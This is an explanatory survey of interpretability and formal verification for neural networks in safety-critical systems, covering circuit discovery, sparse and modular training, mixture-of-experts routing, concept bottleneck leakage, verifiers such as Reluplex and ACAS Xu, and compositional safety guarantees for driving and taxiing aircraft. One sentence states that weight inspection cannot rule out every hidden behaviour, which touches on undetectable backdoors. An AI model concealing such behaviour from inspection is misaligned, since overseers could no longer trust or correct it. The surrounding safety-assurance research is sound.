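Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied how much computation such searches need in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). One basic problem is to find a circuit, no larger than a given size, that reproduces a network's output on one input by itself. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. Requiring the circuit to work on all inputs puts the problem in a class believed to be even harder. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be roughly the smallest.

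The proofs concern the worst case for simple layered networks, and trained networks might be easier. Adolfi and colleagues grant this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. They are more hopeful about changing the question. Programs that solve other NP-complete problems often do well in practice, and some of the single-input searches can be translated into a form those programs accept.

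A less ambitious search is fast in every case. Suppose an analyst puts the neurons in any order and removes them one by one. The behaviour is intact at the start and gone by the end, so at some point a single removal breaks it. Repeatedly halving the range finds that point in about 20 checks for a million neurons. The result is a circuit that works on the chosen input and contains at least one necessary neuron, though the others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular automated tools are well suited to finding such circuits, which would help explain why the circuits these tools find can look right on the test data and then fail elsewhere.

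Hadad and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Their program also removes components one at a time, but before each removal it runs a verifier on the full network and the proposed circuit together. The verifier must prove that their outputs stay close for every small change to a set of chosen images, not only for sampled changes. The researchers compared these circuits with ones that the same program found by sampling. The verified circuits always stayed faithful throughout the range of small changes, and the table shows how often the sampled ones did.

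| Images | Sampled circuits that stayed faithful | Time per sampled circuit | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The verified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 29.6 filters for traffic signs against 28.9 for the sampled circuits. So the sampled circuits were about the right size but often contained the wrong filters, and nobody would have known without the proof. The verified search takes thousands of times as long and works only on networks small enough for today's verifiers. It also doesn't solve the problem of multiple explanations, because proving that one circuit is faithful doesn't rule out others.

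Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method of inspecting a network's weights can rule out every kind of hidden behaviour.

### How the parts score, and how far they are from a car

| Test | Latents of autoencoders and transcoders | Rank-one pieces of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Defined interface | Known directions for reading and writing, but in a stand-in for the network | Known directions in the network itself, but many pieces meet at each nonlinearity |
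| A job that someone can state | Often, as a label based on examples | Often, as a label based on examples |
| Stability under retraining | Doubtful, since many latents change when only the tool is rerun | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Properties that combine | Weak: transcoders can depend on each other's errors | A goal of the method, met only against short attacks |

The second row needs a caveat. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model label each piece in about eight words, based on up to 30 examples. A label like this is a good starting point for investigation, but unlike a contract, it doesn't define the limits of what the piece does. Some labels were also wrong. Two pieces respond mainly to positions near the start of a text, which their labels didn't reflect.

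The kind of data separates these studies from a pedestrian detector more than size does, and the detector may well be smaller than the decomposed language model. Text consists of tokens from a fixed list, and a reader can often see what 30 examples have in common. Pixel values vary continuously, and a feature in a detector may depend on contrast, scale and position in ways that are hard to put into words. The detector also outputs box coordinates, so an analyst has to decide how far a box may move before the output counts as changed. Bushnaq and colleagues name vision models as a next step for their method.

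The traffic-sign and taxiing networks that Hadad and colleagues studied are much closer to the car's detector. But their proofs cover small changes to chosen images and show only that a circuit agrees with its network. If the network misreads a sign in low sun, a faithful circuit will misread it too. The nearest case for control is TaxiNet, whose images are used to estimate an aircraft's position on the taxiway. The experiments treated these images separately, but when an aircraft is taxiing, each steering correction changes the camera's next image.

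## Networks trained to have separable parts

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition to look for parts in a trained network. They can instead change the training so that separate parts form. Penalties, noise and forced sparsity encourage the weights to separate, but training determines where the boundaries fall. Routers and named intermediate outputs fix some boundaries in advance, though training still determines what the network computes on either side.

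### Penalties and noise

The most direct pressure is a penalty on connections between groups of neurons, for example

loss = task error + λ × (connection weight that crosses between groups),

where a larger λ favours separation more strongly. Filan and colleagues, who had looked for clusters in ordinary networks, also trained small fully connected networks to form them. The networks became more clustered with little loss of accuracy. But a penalty like this rewards tidy wiring, whatever the groups do. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, cites earlier work in which image networks trained to cluster had smaller circuits for each class, yet the clusters were no more specialised in particular classes.

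Qian and colleagues used noise to obtain separate channels for their four unrelated functions. Their network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons. During training, they added noise with variance σ²|h|^α to every hidden neuron, where h is the neuron's activity. With α = 0, the noise is equally strong everywhere. With α = 1, its variance grows in proportion to activity, roughly as in some biological neurons, and with α = 2, in proportion to the square of activity.

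The researchers counted the modules by comparing the incoming weights of every pair of neurons in a layer and treating the similarities as links in a graph. The graph's Laplacian, a standard matrix built from those links, has one eigenvalue of zero for each separate group of linked neurons. Four channels should therefore give four eigenvalues near zero, followed by a jump. The jump appeared after the fourth eigenvalue when α was 1 or 2, but not when it was 0.

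The damage that noise does explains the difference. A neuron's noise reaches the next layer through its outgoing weights, so the expected extra error is proportional to

the sum over neurons of |h|^α × (the neuron's squared outgoing weights).

With α = 0, the penalty no longer depends on activity and becomes the standard penalty on squared weights, which mixing does not increase. For α = 2, suppose the two-neuron network has independent signals that are equally likely to have any value from 0 to 3. Each neuron's squared outgoing weights add up to 1, so the penalty is the average squared activity, summed over both neurons. For linear neurons, this is 6 both with one signal per neuron and after the 45-degree rotation. But if the neurons replace negative values with zero, the rotated network must add a constant of 2.12 to keep n₁ from going negative, which raises its penalty to 10.5. In the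 experiments too, noise with α = 2 produced modules in nonlinear networks but not in a linear one.

Qian and colleagues then removed the noise and added the expression itself to the loss, which also produced four modules. They made the task harder by rotating two inputs together before applying the functions, or two outputs together afterwards. The network mixed the two channels only in the first layer when the inputs were rotated, and only in the last layer when the outputs were rotated.

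Stronger noise made the networks more modular but less accurate. The number of training examples needed for modules to appear also grew exponentially with the number of independent functions, because the network has to learn from data which inputs don't affect which outputs. This growth is a serious obstacle for a pedestrian detector, which may have far more than four factors to separate.

Given enough data, networks trained with the new penalty were more robust to noise at test time than networks trained with the standard one. In a mixed network, the effects of irrelevant inputs have to cancel exactly, and noise disrupts the cancellation. The test favoured the new penalty, though, because the researchers had derived the penalty from the same kind of noise.

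The paper tested generalisation in a different experiment, in which the researchers wired the modules in by hand and used only the standard penalty. The task was a bell-shaped function of two inputs, and the training data covered only cases where both inputs had the same sign. The network with a separate channel for each input remained about as accurate when the signs differed. A fully connected network did much worse, as did one with the same narrow middle but a fully connected first layer. Even with separate channels, two or three runs in 20 learned another function that fitted the training data but failed elsewhere. There is evidence, then, that activity-dependent penalties can find modules and that built-in modules can help generalisation, but whether modules found by the penalty also help is untested.

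### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Because each neuron has so few connections, a concept is hard to spread across many neurons.

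The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze every other node at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same overall prediction error. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another registers which kind it is, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string. Deleting the circuits from the full models severely damaged performance on the tasks.

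By studying a circuit for closing brackets, the researchers predicted how the whole model would fail, which is what engineers want from studying a part. The model chooses between one closing bracket and two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers expected the full model to make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same kind of mistake.

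The parts are still not fully separate. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. In the bracket circuit, six channels have 283 connections. A description of what a component does in one task therefore doesn't cover everything it does.

Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability, by Gao and colleagues' estimate, partly because current chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights had both smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*,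 a review from November 2026, still lists the size limit and the extra computation as problems. The size limit matters less for a pedestrian detector, which may have only millions of weights, than for a leading language model. The computation needed to run the network matters more, because the car has to process each image in a fraction of a second.

### Whether the small circuits are real

*weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 replication, found smaller circuits in sparse models on two language tasks and a weaker effect on a third. It also found that the search can produce circuits for things the model does not do. The author searched for a circuit that follows men's names with "is" and women's names with "when", which makes no sense in the test sentences, and found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he"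 or "she", had about ten nodes.

A second experiment used sentences in which one person urges another to do something, and the model has to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. The examples used to search for circuits always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, which means it mostly used the first name. But many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that almost always got those sentences wrong. The replication attributes this to the search, not to sparse training. Its author set the removed nodes to zero and suspects that freezing them at their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits.

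Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights rather than circuits. They deleted a weight, noted which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. For a rule to count as good, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25%. The table shows how many weights had a rule that worked reliably on new text.

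| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python by Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on short stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on short stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparse training increased the share of weights with a reliable rule about sixfold, but roughly nine in ten of the surviving weights still had none.

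Designers can also limit how many neurons are active and leave the weights dense. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each block to be active on any token. A language model given a description of a neuron was right 87% of the time about which passages would activate it, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same prediction error and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed blocks eight times as wide to reach that error. In 14 of 15 further examples, at most 50 neurons were enough to reproduce a prediction, and the median was 12.

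Because this model's real units are known, Korznikov and colleagues could use it to test tools that look for parts. The directions found by a transcoder had an average similarity of 0.71 to the nearest true output directions, compared with 0.47 for those found by a sparse autoencoder. Both tools were set to the correct number of units and the correct number active at once, which nobody knows for an ordinary network.

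All of these models process text. Zhang deleted weights from an image Transformer after training, which takes less compute than sparse training. Deleting 70% of them, followed by some retraining, doubled a measure of how cleanly the weights split into clusters, from 0.27 to 0.54, and deleting 90% raised it to 1.03. But the circuits behind the network's decisions about individual classes did not shrink. They held about 15% of the nodes in the original network and 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more in the main pruned versions, and they overlapped as much as before. This is direct evidence that modular weights need not mean modular computation. It doesn't settle whether sparse training would help a vision network, since Gao and colleagues' models had far more weights set to zero and were trained under that constraint.

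### Experts chosen by a router

A mixture-of-experts model has boundaries before training begins. Some of its layers contain several subnetworks, called experts, side by side. For each token, a small trained component called the router scores the experts, and only the few with the highest scores run. The layer's output is

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … ,

where Eᵢ(x) is an expert's output and gᵢ is its score, or zero if the router did not choose it. Designers use the arrangement mainly to save computation. It does give analysts one firm guarantee, which is that an unchosen expert contributes nothing to that token at that layer. It does not give the experts separate jobs.

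In 2024, Jiang and colleagues found that the choice of expert in Mixtral, an open language model, followed syntax more than subject. They found little sign that one expert handled law, another biology and so on. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeats the analysis on a newer model. A few of its experts strongly favoured one kind of text, but across whole layers the experts did not correspond to the subject categories.

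Experts can specialise in something narrower than a subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts in late layers that do small jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, whatever the text is about. *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that in a model with a specially designed router, one expert handled 78% of the code tokens and another 71% of the proper nouns, while the rest had broader roles.

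A figure like 78% is the share of the code that the expert handled, and code could still be a small share of the expert's tokens. If code made up 2% of the text and the expert handled one sixteenth of all tokens, code would be only a quarter of the tokens it handled. We also can't tell from this figure whether removing the expert would damage anything else.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examines the neurons inside the experts. Different subjects use different words, so the researchers compared only the few token types that appeared in all 18 of their groups of texts. The same tokens still activated different neurons in different subjects. Neurons specific to one subject were inside experts that served several, so the designers' division of the network into experts did not match how its functions were divided.

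Information also bypasses the experts through residual connections, which carry each token's activations past them, while attention layers shared by all the experts mix information between tokens. An expert that the router skips for one word can still affect how the network processes that word, through an earlier word that the expert did process. If an engineer deletes an expert, the router sends its tokens to others, which may partly compensate for the loss. The router is also trained, so any argument that relies on an expert's function also needs evidence that the router routes tokens correctly.

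### Named outputs and what leaks through them

Designers can also choose where to divide a network and what the values passed between the parts represent. In a concept bottleneck model, one network turns an image into scores for named concepts, and a second network makes the decision from those scores alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues studied this design in 2020 using knee X-rays and photographs of birds. A doctor can read the intermediate scores and correct a wrong one to see how the decision changes. Some driving systems similarly pass a list of detected objects to a separate planner.

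This looks like the interface that trained networks lack. It has a few defined channels, each with a stated meaning, and their names stay the same after retraining. But a score can take many values, so it can carry more information than its name suggests.

Suppose a self-driving car has one network whose only named output is "pedestrian", where any score above 0.5 counts as yes, and a second network that uses this score to set how hard the car brakes. Good braking also depends on distance, which has no output of its own. If the two networks train together, the first may learn to give 0.95 for a pedestrian nearby and 0.75 for one far away. Both scores count as yes, so a test of whether the output detects pedestrians would find no errors, even though the second network also uses the exact score as a measure of distance. An engineer who corrected a score from 0.75 to 1 would expect no change,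 since both mean yes, but the car would brake as if the pedestrian were nearby.

In 2021 Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed that the scores in such models encode information beyond the chosen concepts, a problem researchers call leakage. They also showed that leakage makes explanations of the final decision misleading and that the obvious remedies do not fully prevent it.

Training the two networks separately stops training from pushing the first to encode distance in its score, but the score may still correlate with distance because nearby pedestrians are easier to recognise. If the second network is trained on the first one's scores, it can learn to rely on that correlation. It may then work badly with a replacement detector that is just as accurate but gives high scores in different cases. Training the second network on true yes-or-no labels prevents this, but in use it will receive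 intermediate scores that it never saw in training.

Rounding every score to yes or no limits how much information can leak, but leakage is still possible when there are many concepts. Twenty yes-or-no outputs can form about a million patterns, and joint training could give some of them meanings that the concept names don't describe. Rounding may also reduce accuracy if the decision depended on the leaked information. In the example, the sensible fix is to add a named output for distance and test it.

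The named concept scores also have to be the second network's only input. If it receives other image features too, correct scores no longer show what the decision was based on.

### Splitting a network for a safety case

Schwalbe and Schels, both at the German automotive supplier Continental, proposed using named concepts to make it easier to show that car vision networks are safe. Their 2020 paper, *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, refers to the car industry's standard for functional safety. They suggested finding directions in a trained network's activations that represent concepts such as "head" or "foot", and writing rules that relate these concepts, for example that a head usually belongs to a pedestrian. Engineers would use verification software to check whether the network followed the rules, and retrain it if it didn't.

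Their second suggestion was to cut the network at those concepts. Engineers would prune weak connections, split the network into smaller ones where the concepts appear, retrain the pieces if necessary and assess each one separately. Schwalbe and Schels rightly required a useful split to have clear interfaces and functions. But finding a concept in a layer does not create a clear interface, because the later layers can still use everything else in that layer. Passing on only the concepts might remove information the network needs, while passing on the whole layer would leave the original interface unchanged.

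They tested only the search for concepts, not the splitting. They used a small classifier that recognised 15 kinds of traffic sign with 98.2% accuracy, and trained a simple detector on one layer's activations to locate the digit "3" on speed limit signs. The best version had an average overlap of 0.47 with the correct area, where 1 is perfect. So the layer contained usable information about the digit, but it remains unknown whether the classifier would work if the later layers received only the digits. Schwalbe's thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods* (2022), extended the search to full-size object detectors and used the concepts to check rules while the detector ran, which exposed a substantial number of errors. The thesis left the detectors whole, and its summary reports no test of splitting.

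Schwalbe and Schels argued for splitting networks partly on the grounds that the effort of a safety argument "increases exponentially with the size of the network". They offered no measurements and cited Johnson's *The Increasing Risks of Risk Assessment* (2018). In the abstract, Johnson argues more modestly that AI makes the probability and consequences of accidents hard to reason about, and gives no growth rate.

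The claim is too strong as a general statement because some evidence does not depend on network size. To show with 95% confidence that a detector errs on fewer than one image in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent, representative images without an error, whether the detector has one million weights or 100 million. Exponential growth is plausible for exhaustive analysis of a network's internals, where combinations multiply. Forty neurons that can each be on or off have up to 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations, but if they are split into two independent groups of 20, the groups have only about 2.1 million in total.

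If the effort of analysing a network grows faster than its size, splitting it could save an enormous amount of work. If the effort grows only in proportion to size, splitting saves nothing and adds the work of writing and checking a contract for the boundary between the parts.

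## Proofs about networks and the systems that contain them

The effort of analysing a network is likely to grow fastest when the aim is to prove something about every input in some range. Verifiers are programs that search for such proofs. An engineer supplies the network, a range of inputs and a condition that the outputs should meet. The verifier proves that the condition holds throughout the range, finds an input that breaks it, or stops without an answer. It treats the network as one long formula, so nobody has to know what any part of it does.

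### How a verifier works

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, explain the main methods with a tiny network. Two inputs, each between −1 and 1, feed two neurons,

z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and one of the outputs is y = max(0, z₁ + 3z₂). Suppose an engineer wants a proof that y never exceeds 6.5.

The quickest method bounds each neuron separately. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between 0 and 2, so y is at most 2 + 3 × 2 = 8, which is too weak. The bound is loose because it treats the neurons as independent parts, although they share their inputs. z₁ reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and z₂ is then 0.

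A better method keeps track of the inputs. When h lies between −2 and 2, max(0, h) never rises above the straight line h/2 + 1. Replacing both neurons with their lines gives y ≤ 2x₁ − x₂ + 4, which is at most 7, a closer bound but still too high to complete the proof.

The verifier can now split the problem into two cases. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, z₁ equals x₁ + x₂ exactly, and otherwise z₁ is zero. With z₁ exact and the line still standing in for z₂, the bound drops to 6 in both cases, which completes the proof. (The true maximum is also 6, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1.)

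Each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so *n* such neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. Here one split was enough, and the output neuron needed none because z₁ + 3z₂ is never negative. Verifiers get much of their speed from avoiding splits this way. Those that only compute bounds are faster but often return "unknown".

### What the hardness result implies

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that checking a ReLU network is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input in a given range produces an output in a given range, where straight-line inequalities define both ranges. A claimed example is easy to check by running the network on it. To show that finding one can be hard, Katz and colleagues turned a standard logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, and each clause needs at least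 one of its three entries to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a few neurons can compute each clause as

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if any entry is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the clauses, and the total can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A method that checked every network quickly would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

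A single clause is trivial to solve because there are only eight settings to try. The puzzles are hard because the clauses share variables. If they shared none, a solver could solve each clause separately, just as someone could set each dial of Simon's defective safe separately.

The result concerns the worst case, so the time needed to verify a trained pedestrian detector need not double with every neuron, and the result sets no size beyond which proofs become impossible. Dividing a network would make it easy to verify only if the property to be proved also divided along the same lines.

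### Collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and it scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

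The 45 networks are themselves an example of successful division. The developers divided the task by two further inputs, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and trained a network for each combination. They did this to speed up the system, but it also left each network small enough to verify. Because the boundaries lie between ranges of input, a simple rule can select the right network, and nobody had to find boundaries inside a trained network.

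| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| In one set of cases with the other aircraft directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
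| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11.1 hours |

In principle, 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The verifier needed 1.5 million splits for the first property in the table and far fewer for the others. Katz and colleagues found that fixing about a tenth of the neurons as on or off was often enough for the bounds to determine the rest.

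The counterexample showed a discrepancy between the network and the original table, which simulations had also revealed. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the other aircraft is far away, failed on 35 networks. The developers decided that this behaviour was acceptable and the property had been too strict. A correct proof about the networks' advice doesn't prove that aircraft following it won't collide, because that also depends on how the aircraft move. Katz and colleagues left that proof for future work.

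### How large a network verifiers can handle now

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest with 3,618 queries about 553 networks. The contest still uses the ACAS Xu queries. When these were new, they took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The contest now allows 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu query.

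The networks range from about 100 weights to 138 million, but the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest is the image classifier VGG-16, and some of its queries let only one pixel vary, which leaves far fewer neurons undecided than varying all 150,528 input values. The entry most like a pedestrian detector is a cut-down YOLO network that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and has a much smaller backbone than the original. The verifier has to prove that at least one box still identifies the same object after any small change to the pixels.

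Some of the hardest queries involve image classifiers that researchers trained to make such proofs possible. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in which each colour value runs from 0 to 255. The leading verifier could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each image.

| Allowed change per value | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Proved correct under every allowed change | Timed out |
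|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Widening the network doubled the timeouts for the smaller change and made no difference for the larger one. Networks with these guarantees are also much less accurate than ordinary classifiers, which get well over 90% of these photographs right.

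Verifiers can make mistakes too. The contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, and it includes queries with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Rounding can cause subtler errors. Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results, so a case very close to the limit can come out differently in practice. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully guarantee their results because they used rounded arithmetic themselves.

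### Why written software is easier

Proofs about ordinary programs have advanced much further. A programmer has already divided the program into functions, so a prover can give each one a contract and combine the contracts as in the braking example.

Formal software verification used to be very slow. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a project with Theorem in "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale". For the project, the AI model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. The proofs cover only specific security properties, such as the absence of certain memory errors for inputs up to a set size.

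AI is also speeding up work on network verifiers. Claude wrote most of vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 contest, over two months under the direction of two researchers. But a better prover still benefits from intermediate facts to build on. People can find many of these by looking at a program's functions, but it isn't obvious where to start looking in a trained network.

### A contract for the whole network

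An engineer can also leave the network whole and give it a contract, as with the braking system's detector. The network can then be any size, but the contract has to be strong enough to be useful, and tests have to be able to support it.

An error rate alone is not enough. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the planner that uses its output can cope as long as it gets at least one detection in every five frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is

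0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion.

If a detector misses a pedestrian in 1 frame out of 100 and the misses are independent, the chance of five misses in a row is 1 in 10 billion. If whatever causes one miss also causes the next four, for example dark clothes against a dark hedge, the chance is 1 in 100. The error rate per frame is the same in both cases, but five misses in a row are 100 million times as likely in the second.

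Real detectors probably fall in between. Suppose that 2% of encounters happen in low sun, where the detector misses 40% of frames, and that it misses about 0.2% the rest of the time. The overall miss rate is still about 1%. Even if misses are independent within each lighting condition, five in a row occur in about 0.02 × 0.4⁵ of encounters, or 1 in 4,900. This is about two million times the rate if all misses were independent.

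The contract therefore has to cover correlation between misses. It could limit how often the detector misses five frames in a row under each kind of condition the car will meet. Or it could limit both the overall miss rate *p* and the chance *q* of another miss after any run of misses. The chance of five misses in a row is then at most *p* × *q*⁴, which is one in a million if *p* is 1% and *q* is 10%. Either way, the evidence has to come from sequences of frames, because even a million separate photographs can only be used to estimate *p*, not *q*.

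### Dividing the conditions instead of the network

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) measured how much lasting conditions such as lighting matter in a model of an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. The model's 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. It got the heading right for 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones.

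The researchers divided the aircraft's possible positions and directions into 15 states. For each kind of lighting, they counted how often each true state led to each estimate. They combined these frequencies with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's movement to calculate the probability of moving from any state to any other. The aircraft fails if it strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or points more than 35 degrees away from it.

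Each scenario lasts 20 time steps in one kind of lighting. The researchers summarised each scenario in a table of probabilities and multiplied the tables to get results for a sequence of scenarios. The results below assume at least a 90% chance that the aircraft starts near the centreline and roughly aligned with it.

| Lighting over 40 steps | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
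| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Chosen afresh at every step | 30.7% |

The last row pools all the images, as earlier work had done. Its figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for the dark. An average over conditions doesn't show that darkness lasts, just as a 1% miss rate doesn't show that misses come in runs.

Watson and colleagues also derived a bound for scenarios in an unknown order. If each scenario has a failure probability of at most *ε* and leaves the aircraft in a condition from which this limit still applies, then *k* scenarios in any order fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ. They proved this with *ε* = 0.306 for any mixture of bright and dark, but the bound reaches 84% after five scenarios, which is too high to be reassuring. For bright light alone, they proved it with *ε* = 0.01, which gives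 a bound below 10% after ten scenarios.

Working in parts also saved time. Preparing the summaries took 80 seconds and combining them took almost no time, while analysing a sequence of 64 bright scenarios as a single model took 482 seconds. This approach divides the operating conditions and leaves TaxiNet itself whole.

The model still assumes some independence, because it draws a new estimate at every step with probabilities that depend only on the lighting and the aircraft's current state. If a worn patch of paint misled TaxiNet for ten frames in a row, the model would count this as ten separate chance errors. Watson and colleagues advise caution about their high failure probabilities because the models are highly simplified.

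### Combining proofs with tests

A second approach is to prove what can be proved and test the rest. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a simulated car that brakes automatically for the vehicle ahead. The car estimates the distance to that vehicle by taking the median of readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's contract requires the vehicle ahead to be wide enough, the laser's requires that there be no rain or snow, and the camera has no contract.

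When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are close to the true distance, so the median must be close to it too, whatever the camera reports. Vin and colleagues proved this, so they didn't need to test the 35% of situations that met the conditions. They used all their tests on the other 65%.

| System, after 8 hours of simulation | Guarantee from testing the whole system | Guarantee from contracts and tests |
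|---|---|---|
| Braking car | Safe in at least 91.55% of cases | Safe in at least 94.59% of cases |
| Drone flying along a wall in wind | Meets its requirements in at least 99.61% of cases | Meets its requirements in at least 99.81% of cases |

The confidence is 99.8% for the car and 99.9% for the drone. For the car, 15 minutes of testing with contracts gave a stronger guarantee than eight hours without them.

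If one contract holds with a probability of at least 99% and another with at least 98%, the method gives a lower bound of 97% on the probability that both hold, which is correct however the failures are related. But the method assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, so that a mistake in one test campaign doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. A fault in a shared simulator could break this assumption.

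The gains depend on the sensor contracts, and Vin and colleagues assumed both these contracts and the performance of the brakes. The experiments used no trained perception network. The simulated camera added a little random noise to the true distance, so the results show how to combine evidence about a network but not how to obtain it. The proofs are becoming faster to write. The researchers took a long time to write those for the car by hand, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote similar ones for the drone in a few minutes.

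### When conditions change

All these guarantees assume that the system will operate in conditions that the evidence covers. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to measure how far a new environment undermines a guarantee. Because data are limited, they give each error probability a range instead of a single value, and compute the system's safety for the worst values in those ranges. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the chance that the error probabilities there fall inside the same ranges.

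The result has two parts, such as "we are 90% confident that the model covers this environment, and if it does, the system is safe at least 99% of the time". As the new environment differs more from the old one, the 90% falls while the 99% stays the same. The falling figure shows that the guarantee is becoming less reliable, whereas a single number could stop applying without any sign. But someone must first gather data in the new environment, with the true positions recorded, and a car driving into fog for the first time has no such data.

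### Stating what correct perception is

The ACAS Xu properties were easy to write because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so "the other aircraft is directly ahead" translates into a few inequalities. No comparable set of inequalities on pixel values describes "a pedestrian is ahead".

Researchers who verify image networks usually prove local robustness instead. They take an image with a known label and prove that the network still gives it that label after any change up to some small size. This property is precise and rules out some alarming failures. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give an example in which changing one pixel made a classifier label a red traffic light as green. But a car's image of a new pedestrian will not match any test photograph to within two brightness levels at every pixel, so the proof does not cover it. Even changes with a physical meaning, such as camera movement,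 have to be tiny. In one set of contest queries, the task is to prove that a classifier still recognises an object after the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre.

Some researchers put an image generator in front of the network and verify the two together. In one contest entry, the generator draws a road scene from the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. The property being verified is then about distance, as it should be. But the generator has in effect become part of the specification, and the proof covers only the images it can draw. The proof doesn't cover a pedestrian half hidden by a van, for example, if the generator never draws one.

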